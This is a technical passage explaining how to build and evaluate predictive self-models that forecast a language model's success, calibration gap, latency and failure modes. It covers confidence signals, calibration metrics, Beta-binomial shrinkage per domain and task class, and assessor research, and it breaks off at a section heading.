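# Forecasting a language model's own reliability with a predictive self-model

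## What a predictive self-model forecasts and what it is compared with

A predictive self-model is a learned component of an AI system that forecasts whether the system will succeed at a task, how far its stated confidence will be off, how long it will take and how it may fail. Here, the system is a large language model, a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so it is hard for users to tell from the text alone which answers to rely on. A language model also gives some signs of its own certainty, such as a statement that it is 90% sure. A self-model is worth using only where its forecasts are better than those signs.

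Suppose a user gives an assistant two tasks. One is to say whether a supplier may end a contract early under its notice clause, and the other is to prove an inequality. For each task the assistant can answer directly, reason at length before answering, or hand the task to a person. A self-model might produce these forecasts (the numbers are invented):

| Task and strategy | Probability of success | Calibration gap | Latency | Most likely failure |
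|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, direct answer | 0.84 | +0.10 | 4 seconds | Misses an exception elsewhere in the contract |
| Contract, long reasoning | 0.86 | +0.09 | 70 seconds | Misses an exception elsewhere in the contract |
| Proof, direct answer | 0.30 | +0.55 | 6 seconds | Asserts a step without justifying it |
| Proof, long reasoning | 0.72 | +0.20 | 4 minutes | Runs out of its token budget |

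On the contract, long reasoning raises the chance of a right answer by only two percentage points and takes more than a minute. The assistant should answer directly or, if a one-in-six risk of error is too high for a legal matter, hand the task over. On the proof, long reasoning more than doubles the chance of success. If the assistant had only its overall success rate, 68% across the four rows, it would have no reason to treat the two tasks differently.

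### The four outputs

In general form, a self-model is a function:

f(question, domain, task class, reasoning strategy) → (p, g, t, φ)

The domain is the subject area, such as law or mathematics. The task class is the kind of work, such as interpreting a clause or writing a proof. The reasoning strategy is how the system has the model do the task: answering directly, reasoning at length, using tools, or voting over several attempts. A cell is one combination of domain, task class and strategy, and each row of the table belongs to a different cell. The target model is the language model that does the work. "Self" means only that the system uses forecasts about its own performance. The self-model may be a small separate program. Researchers dispute whether a language model has any special access to its own reliability.

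The output p is the probability that the attempt succeeds. The output g is the calibration gap, which is the target model's mean confidence in a group of answers minus its accuracy on them, so a positive gap means overconfidence. For a single question, g is the gap that the self-model predicts across similar questions. Once the target model has reported its confidence, g is that confidence minus p. Before that, the self-model has to forecast g separately. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) measured calibration gaps on 100 command-line tasks by having models estimate their chance of success before they began. GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38.

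Latency, t, needs its own forecast because it depends on things outside the question. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) points out that a language model processes tokens without measuring elapsed time, and that response time also varies with hardware, request batching, and delays in tools and networks. Generating the same proof can therefore take one minute on one server and three on another.

The output φ gives the probability of each kind of failure if an attempt fails, and these probabilities add up to one. Suvarna and colleagues sorted failed command-line attempts by kind, and the frequent kinds included repeating steps, departing from the task's specification and checking the result too weakly. The kind of failure matters because it affects the remedy. Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, had a second model read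 ten answers to the same question and judge whether they disagreed because the question was ambiguous or because knowledge was missing. Clarifying the question greatly reduced disagreement when the question was ambiguous but did little when knowledge was missing. In the contract example, the remedy for an ambiguous request is to ask the user to clarify it, while a gap in legal knowledge calls for a lawyer.

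### Four kinds of raw confidence

Raw confidence is the target model's own signal of certainty before any correction. Engineers obtain it in four main ways, and the self-model's p has to improve on the result of each.

Token probability comes from the generation process itself. At every step the model assigns a probability to the token it produces, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole answer. Long answers get tiny products, so the usual practice is to take the T-th root for an answer of T tokens:

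confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T)

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a product of 0.36 and a length-normalised confidence of 0.71. An answer of twenty tokens at 0.95 each has almost the same product but a length-normalised confidence of 0.95. Both measures describe a particular wording of the answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) observe in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are both acceptable answers to the same question, so a model has to divide its probability between them.

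P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced, avoids that problem with a second prompt. The prompt shows the model the question and its proposed answer and offers two options, true and false. Software then reads off the probability that the model gives to "true" as its next token, so the model need not write anything. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, gives the computation in terms of logits, the raw scores from which a model derives its token probabilities:

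P(True) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ℓ_true − ℓ_false))

If the score for "true" exceeds the score for "false" by 2, P(True) is 0.88. Phalod adds up the probabilities of spelling variants such as "True" and "TRUE" before making the comparison.

An even simpler method is to ask the model to state, as a percentage, how likely its answer is to be correct, and then divide that number by 100. This works with any model that returns text, including commercial models whose providers withhold token probabilities.

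Agreement among samples takes several independent answers to the same question and uses the share that match the most common answer as the confidence. If seven of ten attempts at the contract question give thirty days' notice, two give sixty and one gives none, the confidence in thirty days is 0.7. The model must generate ten answers instead of one, and the method gives high confidence to a mistake that the model makes every time. The method is also easier to apply to the contract question than to the proof, because two valid proofs may have almost no sentences in common, so someone must first decide which attempts count as the same.

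### Scoring a forecast

A forecast can be good in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely forecast probabilities match observed success rates. For example, about 70% of the answers given a 70% forecast should be right. Discrimination is how well the scores rank successes above failures, regardless of the scores' absolute values. Four measures assess these properties.

The calibration gap compares the two averages, mean forecast and success rate. Expected calibration error (ECE) looks more closely. It sorts the forecasts into bins, takes the absolute difference between the mean forecast and the success rate in each bin, and averages these differences in proportion to the number of forecasts in each bin. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

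Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecastᵢ − outcomeᵢ)²

Lower is better for both. AUROC measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one.

Take five questions of which the target model gets three right, and three sources of forecasts:

| Question | Outcome | Constant | Stated percentage | Self-model |
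|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 2 | right | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| 4 | right | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| **Calibration gap** | | 0.00 | +0.37 | +0.04 |
| **ECE, two bins** | | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.240 | 0.365 | 0.148 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

The self-model's AUROC is 0.83, because the success has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one success and one failure. In the remaining pair, the success on question 4 scores 0.60 and the failure on question 3 scores 0.70. The stated percentages rank every success above every failure, but they average 97% on questions where the model is right 60% of the time. The constant forecast has no calibration error, but it doesn't rank the questions because it gives them all the same score.

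ECE depends on the choice of bins. With two bins split at 0.5, the four higher self-model forecasts share a bin whose mean forecast and success rate are both 0.75, and the ECE is 0.04. With ten equal bins, each forecast has its own bin, and the ECE for the same five forecasts is 0.32. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, object that researchers rarely justify their choice of bins. They also found no calibration figures in the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so developers who need such figures will usually have to measure them.

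### Why calibration is not enough

A model that gives 1,000 answers, gets 900 right, and attaches a confidence of 90% to every one has a calibration gap and an ECE of zero. Even its Brier score, 0.09, looks good. But the confidences don't help a user who has time to check only 100 answers choose which ones, and 100 chosen at random will contain about ten of the 100 errors. A threshold doesn't help either, because any cut-off accepts all the answers or none. The same holds at every accuracy, and *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a forecast that always equals the model's overall accuracy has a calibration error of zero.

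An identity due to the meteorologist Allan Murphy shows where the Brier score hides this. It splits the score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + a(1 − a)

Reliability is the squared calibration error. Resolution measures how much success rates differ between answers with high and low forecasts, and a is the base rate, the share of attempts that succeed. If the forecast is always the base rate, reliability and resolution are both zero, which leaves 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in the example.

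Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, graded 10,705 answers from a small open model, almost all to reading-comprehension questions, and found that 81% were right. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to predict whether each answer was correct. The probe's ECE was 0.22, much worse than the 0.07 for the model's stated confidence, and its Brier score of 0.16 was no better than a constant forecast would get. But the probe's AUROC was 0.88, while that of the stated confidence, which took only eight distinct values, was close to the level of random guessing. Accepting answers with a probe score cut-off of 0.5 kept 76% of the correct answers, and 95% of the accepted answers were right. Using the stated confidence instead meant accepting nearly every answer, and 82% of those were right.

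A developer can correct the probe's calibration error afterwards with a rule that adjusts its scores to match observed success rates without changing their order. By Murphy's identity, removing this error entirely would lower the probe's Brier score to about 0.09. Such a rule cannot create an order among identical scores, so discrimination is harder to obtain than calibration.

The fewer errors a user can tolerate, the better the model's confidence must discriminate between correct and wrong answers. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model that gets a quarter of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut the error rate among the answers it gives to 5%, it would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28%. Published AUROCs for factual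 questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85, so even a model with clearly better discrimination would have to withhold many correct answers to reach that error rate.

Comparisons between cells also need to account for accuracy. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that accuracy alone changes calibration measures. A model that is always 100% confident has an ECE of 0.4 when it is right 60% of the time and 0.1 when it is right 90% of the time. Long reasoning can therefore appear to improve calibration merely by producing more right answers. In up to 60% of the paper's comparisons of stated confidence, adjusting for accuracy reversed whether a model was better calibrated with or without extended reasoning.

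### Which raw signal is hardest to beat

Which confidence measure works best varies with the model and the task. In tests by Nan and colleagues on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, agreement among samples from Llama 3 8B had an AUROC of 0.89, against 0.69 for token probability and 0.64 for the confidence percentage the model stated. Agreement also beat the stated percentage for GPT-4o. Both models are now old, and short numerical answers favour agreement.

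The performance of P(True) is less predictable. For Qwen 7B on a set of science questions, Phalod found that P(True) had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.56 for length-normalised token probability. For TinyLlama on questions built around common misconceptions, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.36, compared with 0.56 for token probability, which means that the model tended to endorse its wrong answers more strongly than its right ones. The performance of token probability depends on which tokens are averaged. In the experiment by Alves and Vermeersch, its AUROC was 0.80 over the answer tokens alone and 0.64 over the whole output, including formatting. Beating a carelessly computed baseline is therefore weak evidence for a self-model, and a fair test compares it with the best raw signal available for the task.

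### Forecasts before and after the answer

A pre-answer forecast uses only the question, while a post-answer forecast also uses the model's answer or reasoning. Token probability, P(True) and agreement among samples all need at least one answer, so the stated percentage is the only one of the four raw signals available beforehand. The assistant in the opening example needs a pre-answer forecast to choose between a direct answer and long reasoning, because by the time it has an answer, it has already spent the time. It can still use a post-answer forecast to decide whether to deliver the result or hand over.

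More information usually improves a model's forecast, but not always. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to state their confidence as a percentage before and after attempting problems in trivia, mathematics and logic. On mathematics, Claude's AUROC rose from 0.50, no better than chance, to 0.79 after the attempt. On logic puzzles, its AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.70 and its ECE worsened from 0.34 to 0.47.

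Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found a similar reversal in programming. They tested three models on 100 software repairs. Forecasts made from the task description and existing code distinguished successes from failures slightly better than forecasts made after reading the proposed repair. For Claude Opus 4.5, the AUROC was 0.64 before reading the repair and 0.55 after, and the other two models showed smaller differences. The samples are too small to establish the difference. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair distracts the model from the difficulty of the task. The evidence of overconfidence was much clearer. After reading the repairs, Gemini 3 Pro forecast 77% success, while the true rate was 22%.

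The two kinds of forecast can overlap. A model that reasons in hidden text may solve a short problem before it states what is meant to be an advance estimate. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, therefore switched off such reasoning when they collected advance estimates on 1,140 short programming tasks. On long tasks, a model can also make forecasts during the attempt. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trains a model to estimate at every step the probability that the whole attempt will succeed, given everything that has happened so far, so that the system can continue, check its work or call for help.

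### Origins in P(IK) and assessors

The idea of training a predictor on a language model's own successes goes back at least to Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. Besides P(True), they defined P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, forecast from the question alone. For each question, they sampled 30 answers from the target model. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labeled "known" and 10 labeled "unknown". They then added a small output layer to the model and trained the whole network to predict these labels.

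After training on trivia, the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions and was well calibrated. On arithmetic, which it had not trained on, its AUROC was 0.93, but its Brier score was 0.19, compared with 0.04 after training that included arithmetic. It could still rank questions by how likely it was to answer them correctly, but the probabilities themselves were inaccurate. On a story-completion task, its forecasts were uniformly too low, with an AUROC of 0.61 and a Brier score of 0.43, worse than the 0.25 that a forecaster gets by putting 50% on everything. Adding examples of that task to the training data improved the AUROC to 0.85 and the Brier score to 0.11. A forecaster that works in one domain therefore needs outcomes from a new domain before anyone can rely on its probabilities there.

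In the same year, Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022) reached a similar idea through work on evaluation in *Training on the Test Set*. Developers normally reduce test results to an average score. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed using the individual results to train an assessor, a separate model that estimates R(r | π, μ), the probability of result r for a system with profile π in situation μ, and wanted every deployed AI system to have one. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024) later applied the approach to language models in *100 instances is all you need* by turning each prompt into a list of numbers and fitting a classifier to past successes and failures. The trained assessor can make predictions without running the target model, though here too predictions were much weaker on kinds of question absent from the training data.

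P(IK) and the assessor both estimate the self-model's p, P(IK) from inside the target model and the assessor from outside it. Neither original proposal singles out the reasoning strategy, but it fits into the assessor's formula as part of the profile π. The target model then has a separate forecast for each strategy.

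## Recording outcomes and estimating success rates by domain and task class

A self-model learns from a log of past attempts, in which each record describes one attempt at one question. For the contract question, a record might look like this (the values are invented):

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | The contract, and "May the supplier end it early?" |
| Domain | Law |
| Task class | Interpreting a clause |
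| Reasoning strategy | Direct answer |
| Model version | Exact name and date, sampling settings, serving software |
| Raw confidence | 0.94, as a stated percentage |
| Graded outcome | 0 (wrong), with the full answer and the grading rule |
| Time taken | 4.2 seconds, 310 tokens |
| Kind of failure | Misses an exception elsewhere in the contract |

The first four fields are the self-model's inputs. The graded outcome is the target for p, and combined with the raw confidence it gives the target for g. The last two fields are the targets for t and φ. The model version shows which records describe the model now in use. The system has to save the raw confidence at the time of the attempt, because a rerun may produce a different answer with a different confidence.

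*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) defines a public format for recording the result of a single test question. Each record has fields for the model, prompt, answer, score, token counts, latency and errors such as timeouts, plus free-form metadata for subject tags. The format has no dedicated field for the model's confidence, so a developer would have to add that to the metadata.

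The settings belong in the record because they can change the outcome. LLaMA 65B, an early open model, has published scores of 63.7% and 48.8% on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, because different programs ran the test. Most published results omit such settings. Across the 31 reporting formats that Batzner and colleagues collected, an average of 23% of entries give the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. The effect of a strategy can also depend on the model version. On CORE-Bench Hard, a test of AI agents, switching to the Claude Code agent software substantially raised accuracy for one version of Claude Opus and lowered it for another.

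The log should keep the full answer as well as the grade. When Batzner and colleagues reran some published tests, they found that the official answers from the model Pythia to a set of reasoning questions were empty and had all scored zero. In the rerun, Pythia gave real answers and scored low, but above zero. A developer with only the grades would have mistaken a serving fault for a lack of ability. Grading rules can also be wrong, and such errors have changed at least one published ranking. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) points out that every benchmark run generates question-level data, which evaluators routinely discard after computing the average. The paper's archive, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million graded responses from 444 models.

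### Choosing domains and task classes

There is no standard list of domains. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) leaves the choice to the application. A company that sells a model may want its reliability across all domains, while a Python developer may need it only for Python. The system must assign each new question to a domain before answering it. Benchmark questions come with subject labels, but users' requests don't, so a deployed system needs a classifier to label them. The classifier will sometimes record an attempt under the wrong domain.

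If a class is too broad, its success rate won't describe any of the tasks in it well. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that on MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of questions about combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those that apply trigonometry to geometry. With equal numbers of each, a single "mathematics" class would give a forecast of 62% for both, about 13 percentage points too low for the first type and too high for the second.

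Zeng and colleagues derive finer classes from the questions. A language model first describes the ability each question requires. Software turns the descriptions into lists of numbers, groups similar ones and splits each group again, which produces a tree running from broad abilities to narrow ones. A language model then names each group. The method finds weaknesses by testing whether accuracy in a group is significantly below a chosen threshold. It reports the group only if its larger subgroups are also below the threshold, and otherwise searches further down the tree. The search stops at groups with too few questions. The method runs many tests without correcting for their number, so some groups will look weak by chance.

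A coarse rate also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a model is right on 90% of legal questions and 60% of programming questions. Its overall rate is 84% for a user who asks four legal questions for every programming question, and 66% for a user who asks four programming questions for every legal one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore weight each domain by its expected share of use. Software engineers call the set of these shares an operational profile.

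### Variation among tasks on the same data

Even a narrow subject can contain very different tasks. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models predict a missing value in a table, such as whether a diabetic patient will return to hospital within 30 days. They used 31 datasets on subjects including medicine, finance and transport. The model read one row at a time as text, with one column hidden and no solved examples (hence "zero-shot"), and the researchers took its prediction from its token probabilities. Besides each dataset's usual target, they hid up to ten other columns in turn, which made 316 tasks.

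Each task's score is its AUROC, which here measures how well the predictions rank rows with the outcome above rows without it. For GPT-4o-mini, many datasets had some tasks with an AUROC below 0.5, which is worse than guessing, and others above 0.9. Differences between datasets accounted for only 19% of the variance in AUROC, and differences among tasks on the same dataset accounted for the other 81%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share between datasets was 13%. A model's average AUROC on a dataset's other columns therefore poorly predicted its AUROC on the usual target.

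Because some columns are hard for any method to predict, Ren and colleagues divided each AUROC by that of XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method trained on labelled rows. On this relative measure, the share of variance that lay between datasets rose to 53% for GPT-4o-mini and 48% for Llama, so the models did have stronger and weaker subjects. But a self-model has to forecast whether an attempt will succeed, and that probability falls whether the task is hard for every method or the model itself lacks skill.

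The spread of a model's predictions was a better guide, and it required no graded outcomes. Across the 31 usual targets, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's predictions explained about 60% of the variance in its AUROC, but only 27% for Llama. A low spread reveals one common failure, which was to give nearly the same prediction for every row. GPT-4o's ratings of its own skill from a description of the task were less informative, and the smaller models' ratings were unrelated to their results. The study had models that are now old predict uncertain outcomes, so the exact percentages may not carry over to newer models or to questions with definite answers.

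### A success rate for each cell

The simplest self-model is a table with one success rate for each combination of domain and task class. Each rate can be estimated as the share of recorded attempts that succeeded, but after a single attempt this is either 0% or 100%. Shrinkage corrects for this by moving each cell's rate towards the overall rate, more strongly when the cell has few attempts.

The usual method is the Beta-binomial model. It treats a cell's true success rate as a draw from a Beta distribution, which covers the numbers from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, α and β. Before any attempts, the expected rate is α / (α + β). After s successes in n attempts, the distribution becomes Beta(α + s, β + n − s), and the expected rate is

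(s + α) / (n + α + β)

The starting distribution, or prior, thus has the same effect as α earlier successes and β earlier failures. Suppose the overall success rate is 75% and a developer gives it the weight of 12 attempts. The prior is then Beta(9, 3):

| Attempts in the cell | Observed rate | Shrunk rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.75 |
| 2 right of 4 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 7 right of 8 | 0.875 | 0.80 |
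| 70 right of 80 | 0.875 | 0.86 |

For 7 successes in 8 attempts, the estimated success rate is (7 + 9) / (8 + 12) = 0.80. With ten times as many attempts at the same observed rate, the prior has little effect.

The weight of the prior should depend on how much the cells differ. *DIAG* (2026), which uses the same formula to score mathematics topics by how often they yield useful training data, fixes the weight at a small constant. A developer can also calculate the weight from the spread of true rates across cells. A Beta distribution with mean m and weight k has variance m(1 − m) / (k + 1), so Beta(9, 3) implies that true rates have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points across cells. With the same mean, the right weight would be 74 attempts if the standard deviation were 5 points, and about 4 if it were 20 points.

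Observed success rates vary more than true rates because of chance, so it is better to estimate the true rates and their spread together. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) does this with a hierarchical model, which places a distribution over α and β, and shows that it reduces the noise from tasks with few questions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues add a level, so that the estimate for a subdomain with little data also uses data from other subdomains in the same domain. The estimate for a new kind of contract question would then start from the success rate in law instead of the rate across all subjects.

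Shrinkage helps on average but can mislead in unusual cells. The direct-answer proofs from the opening example have a true success rate of 30%, but after 12 attempts the estimate under the Beta(9, 3) prior will average 53%. The system would still badly overestimate its success rate on the task where a warning matters most. *Calibrating hierarchical Bayesian domain inference for a proportion* (2025) explains that intervals from hierarchical models contain the true value at the stated rate across all domains together, but not necessarily in each one, and that a poorly specified model can add bias even as it narrows the intervals.

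### How many attempts a cell needs

The standard error of a success rate p after n attempts is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 100 attempts with an 80% success rate, it is 4 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 8 points either way. Halving that margin takes 400 attempts in total.

Telling two cells apart takes more. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates p₁ and p₂, in a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, each cell needs about

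n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing an 80% success rate from 60% takes about 80 attempts per cell, and distinguishing it from 75% takes about 1,100. The two contract strategies in the opening example, at 84% and 86%, would need about 5,000 attempts each, though running each question under both strategies can lower the number. A system with ten domains, five task classes and four strategies has 200 cells, so 1,100 attempts in each would total 220,000. Most cells in a real log will have far fewer attempts, so the choice of prior matters.

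These figures are also valid only if the attempts are independent. A hundred attempts at the same ten questions show how well the model does on those ten questions but give much less information about the rest of the cell. A developer should therefore count distinct questions as well as attempts.

Expert grading on this scale is expensive, and a deployed system may have only its users' reactions, which can be a biased sample. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and users react to 10% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Of every 1,000 answers, 80 right ones and 60 wrong ones get a reaction, so the apparent success rate is 57%. Collecting more reactions will not correct this bias. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback for Large Language Model Quality Estimation* (2026) addresses it by estimating the two reaction rates along with the quality of the answers in each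 cluster.

### LADDER

*LADDER* (Yin, Liang et al., 2026) tested how well 18 language models and several statistical methods could recover success rates by domain from unreliable feedback. Each model went through 50 sessions of 50 questions, drawn from a pool of 500 in 20 MMLU subjects. A simulated user with expertise in three subjects replied to each answer. The user was instructed to confirm right answers and correct wrong ones in those subjects, but might accept wrong answers in others. In one session, Qwen-Plus wrongly answered a question about American attitudes to free media with 85% confidence, and the user thanked it for the information.

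The researchers compared estimates at five levels of information:

| Level | Information | Estimate for each subject |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 50% throughout |
| 1 | Names of the subjects | The model's own guess |
| 2 | User feedback | The model's reading of the history, or a statistical estimate |
| 3 | Verified outcomes | Exact counts |
| 4 | The true success rates | The model's repetition of them |

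They compared each estimated rate p̂ with the observed rate p* in D subjects, using three measures. The profile score, which they call Capability Boundary Fidelity, is one minus the mean absolute error:

profile score = 1 − (1/D) × Σ |p̂ − p*|

The signed bias is the mean of p̂ − p*, so a positive value means that the estimates are too high overall. The centred shape error first subtracts each profile's own average and then takes the mean absolute difference:

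shape error = (1/D) × Σ |(p̂ − mean p̂) − (p* − mean p*)|

This measures errors in the differences between subjects, whatever the overall level. An invented example with three subjects shows why the profile score is not enough:

| | Law | Biology | Logic | Profile score | Signed bias | Shape error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 | | | |
| Flat estimate | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
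| Low estimate | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.00 |

The flat estimate has the higher profile score, although it contains no information about which subject is hardest. The low estimate gets every difference between subjects right, and adding 0.25 to each figure would make it perfect. Something similar happened with real models at level 1. DeepSeek-V4-Pro underestimated its success rates by 68 percentage points on average and had a profile score of 0.32, compared with 0.86 for GPT-5.5, but the two models' shape errors were almost equal, at 0.103 and 0.106.

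At level 2, fixed rules converted the users' replies into positive or negative labels. Most replies were too vague to label, so only 5% to 16% of answers received one. A session therefore produced at most about eight labels for 20 subjects. With so little data, using the overall average of the labels for every subject gave a higher profile score than four domain-specific estimators on 14 of the 18 models. For GPT-5.5, the average scored 0.80 and the Beta estimator scored 0.60.

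This is weaker evidence against domain estimates than it seems. The domain-specific estimators fall back on 50% for a subject with no labels, and the Beta estimator's Beta(1, 1) prior also shrinks estimates towards 50%. That is a poor guess for GPT-5.5, which was right 93% of the time. The overall average lost on four models. Three were the least accurate, at 42% to 61%, where 50% is a reasonable guess. The fourth was Qwen-Max, for which the rules missed most of the users' confirmations. Shrinking towards the overall rate would have avoided the problem, but Yin and colleagues did not test it.

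The result also depends on the amount of feedback. With broader rules that recognised more of the replies, the overall average led on 11 models instead of 14. When the researchers combined all 50 sessions of each model, the average led on only eight. Even then, domain estimates did not always capture real differences. For GPT-5.5, the Beta estimator's shape error was 0.089, higher than the 0.051 of a flat profile. For GPT-5.4-mini, it was 0.105, lower than the flat profile's 0.132.

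Missing labels lowered the profile score more than wrong ones did. In the combined data, simple counts of the labels had a mean profile score of 0.852. Correcting every wrong label raised it to 0.886, and supplying the missing labels as well raised it to 1. The models' own guesses were often a better starting point than sparse feedback. At level 1, with no history, 11 of the 18 models had a higher profile score than the overall average of the labels from a session did.

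The choice of domains affects the score too. Merging the 20 subjects into four broad categories raised the flat profile's score for GPT-5.4 from 0.91 to 0.97, because merging averages out the differences between subjects that a flat profile ignores. Profile scores are therefore comparable only when the domains are the same.

At level 4, all 18 models correctly repeated the success rates they were given. Calculating the rates from individual outcomes was harder. The researchers gave three models a complete and correct list of outcomes for 398 questions and asked for the success rate in each subject. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.989 and 0.995, but the small Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.835. Ordinary software can count outcomes exactly, so a system should keep the totals outside the model and supply them when needed.

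### Why an accurate summary may not predict new tasks

Exact counts score a perfect 1 in LADDER because the estimate and the target come from the same answers. To test prediction, Yin and colleagues ran six Qwen models with ReAct, a strategy that alternates reasoning with tool use. They used each model's success rate on the first four questions in each subject to forecast its success rate on the next four. Counts by subject beat the overall average for only two of the six models. Using these counts reduced the mean absolute error from 0.206 to 0.171 for Qwen3-14B but increased it from 0.237 to 0.285 for Qwen2.5-7B. The Beta estimator also beat the average for two models, in one case by just 0.002.

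Chance explains much of this. A model with a true success rate of 75% in a subject gets all four questions right about 32% of the time, and a forecast based on that count would then be 100% for the next four. The success rate on those next four is just as noisy, so even a forecaster that knew the true rate would have a mean error of 0.16. Forecasting with the overall average gave errors between 0.17 and 0.24. This left little room for any method to do better, so the test cannot show that subjects are irrelevant.

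A larger log reduces this noise but does not make new tasks resemble old ones. The study by Ren and colleagues suggests how much tasks can differ even when they use the same data. Recorded rates may also be unreliable when the model changes strategy. In all six configurations of the ReAct test, success rates from direct answers forecast ReAct results less accurately than the overall average did. Before relying on rates by cell, a developer should hold back the most recent records and check that the rates predict them better than the overall average does.

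A success rate gives every task in a cell the same forecast, so its AUROC within that cell is 0.5 even when the rate is correct. In the contract cell, a one-page agreement and a hundred-page agreement with conflicting clauses both get 0.84, and they would still get the same forecast if the log contained more attempts.

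## Predicting success on a single question

To give the two contracts different forecasts, a self-model needs information about each question as well as its cell. One simple way to add it is logistic regression, which adjusts a starting value for features of the question:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The left side is the log-odds of success. Each x is a feature of the question, each w is a weight learned from the log, and b is the starting value for the cell. In an invented example, b is 2.2 for the contract cell, a length of more than 50 pages lowers the log-odds by 1.0, and conflicting clauses lower them by 0.9. The one-page agreement gets a forecast of 0.90, and the hundred-page agreement with conflicting clauses gets 0.57. If 82% of contracts are like the first and 18% like the second, the average forecast is still 0.84, but the AUROC within the cell rises from 0.50 to 0.68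 and the Brier score falls from 0.134 to 0.118. If the features are useless, their weights go to zero and the forecast returns to the cell's success rate.

Most current assessors replace this formula with a more flexible classifier, and they differ mainly in their inputs. The table lists four kinds of input, roughly in order of the cost of building the assessor:

| Input | Available before the answer? | Work for each forecast |
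|---|---|---|
| Text features or an embedding of the question | Yes | One pass through a small model, or less |
| Ratings of what the question demands | Yes | Several ratings by a large language model |
| The question, read by a fine-tuned language model | Yes | One pass through that model |
| The question and the answer, read by a fine-tuned language model | No | The target model's answer, then one pass |

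A developer who can read the target model's internal activations can also train a probe on them.

### Text features and embeddings

The simplest features are word counts. Another option is an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Pacchiardi and colleagues compared word counts, two older methods that average the embeddings of the question's individual words, and an OpenAI model that embeds the whole question as 3,072 numbers. The OpenAI embedding most often gave the best predictions, and its first 1,024 numbers were enough.

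An assessor of this kind needs a log of outcomes for each target model, so outcomes have to be collected again for every new model. Pacchiardi and colleagues reduced this work with a generic assessor, trained on the results of many earlier models. It represents each model by its successes and failures on about 100 reference questions, which are the only ones a new model has to answer. The assessor then predicts success on a new question by combining those results with features of the question, often its similarity to each reference question.

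On familiar kinds of question, the generic assessor did almost as well as assessors trained on thousands of the new model's own results. Choosing reference questions at random worked about as well as more elaborate methods. Even an assessor trained on thousands of the new model's results performed poorly on some kinds of question absent from the training data.

Embeddings may transfer badly because they mainly capture a text's topic. An easy and a hard problem about prime numbers can have similar embeddings, and an assessor that has learned which topics the model handles well has little basis for predicting success on a new one.

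### Rating what a question demands

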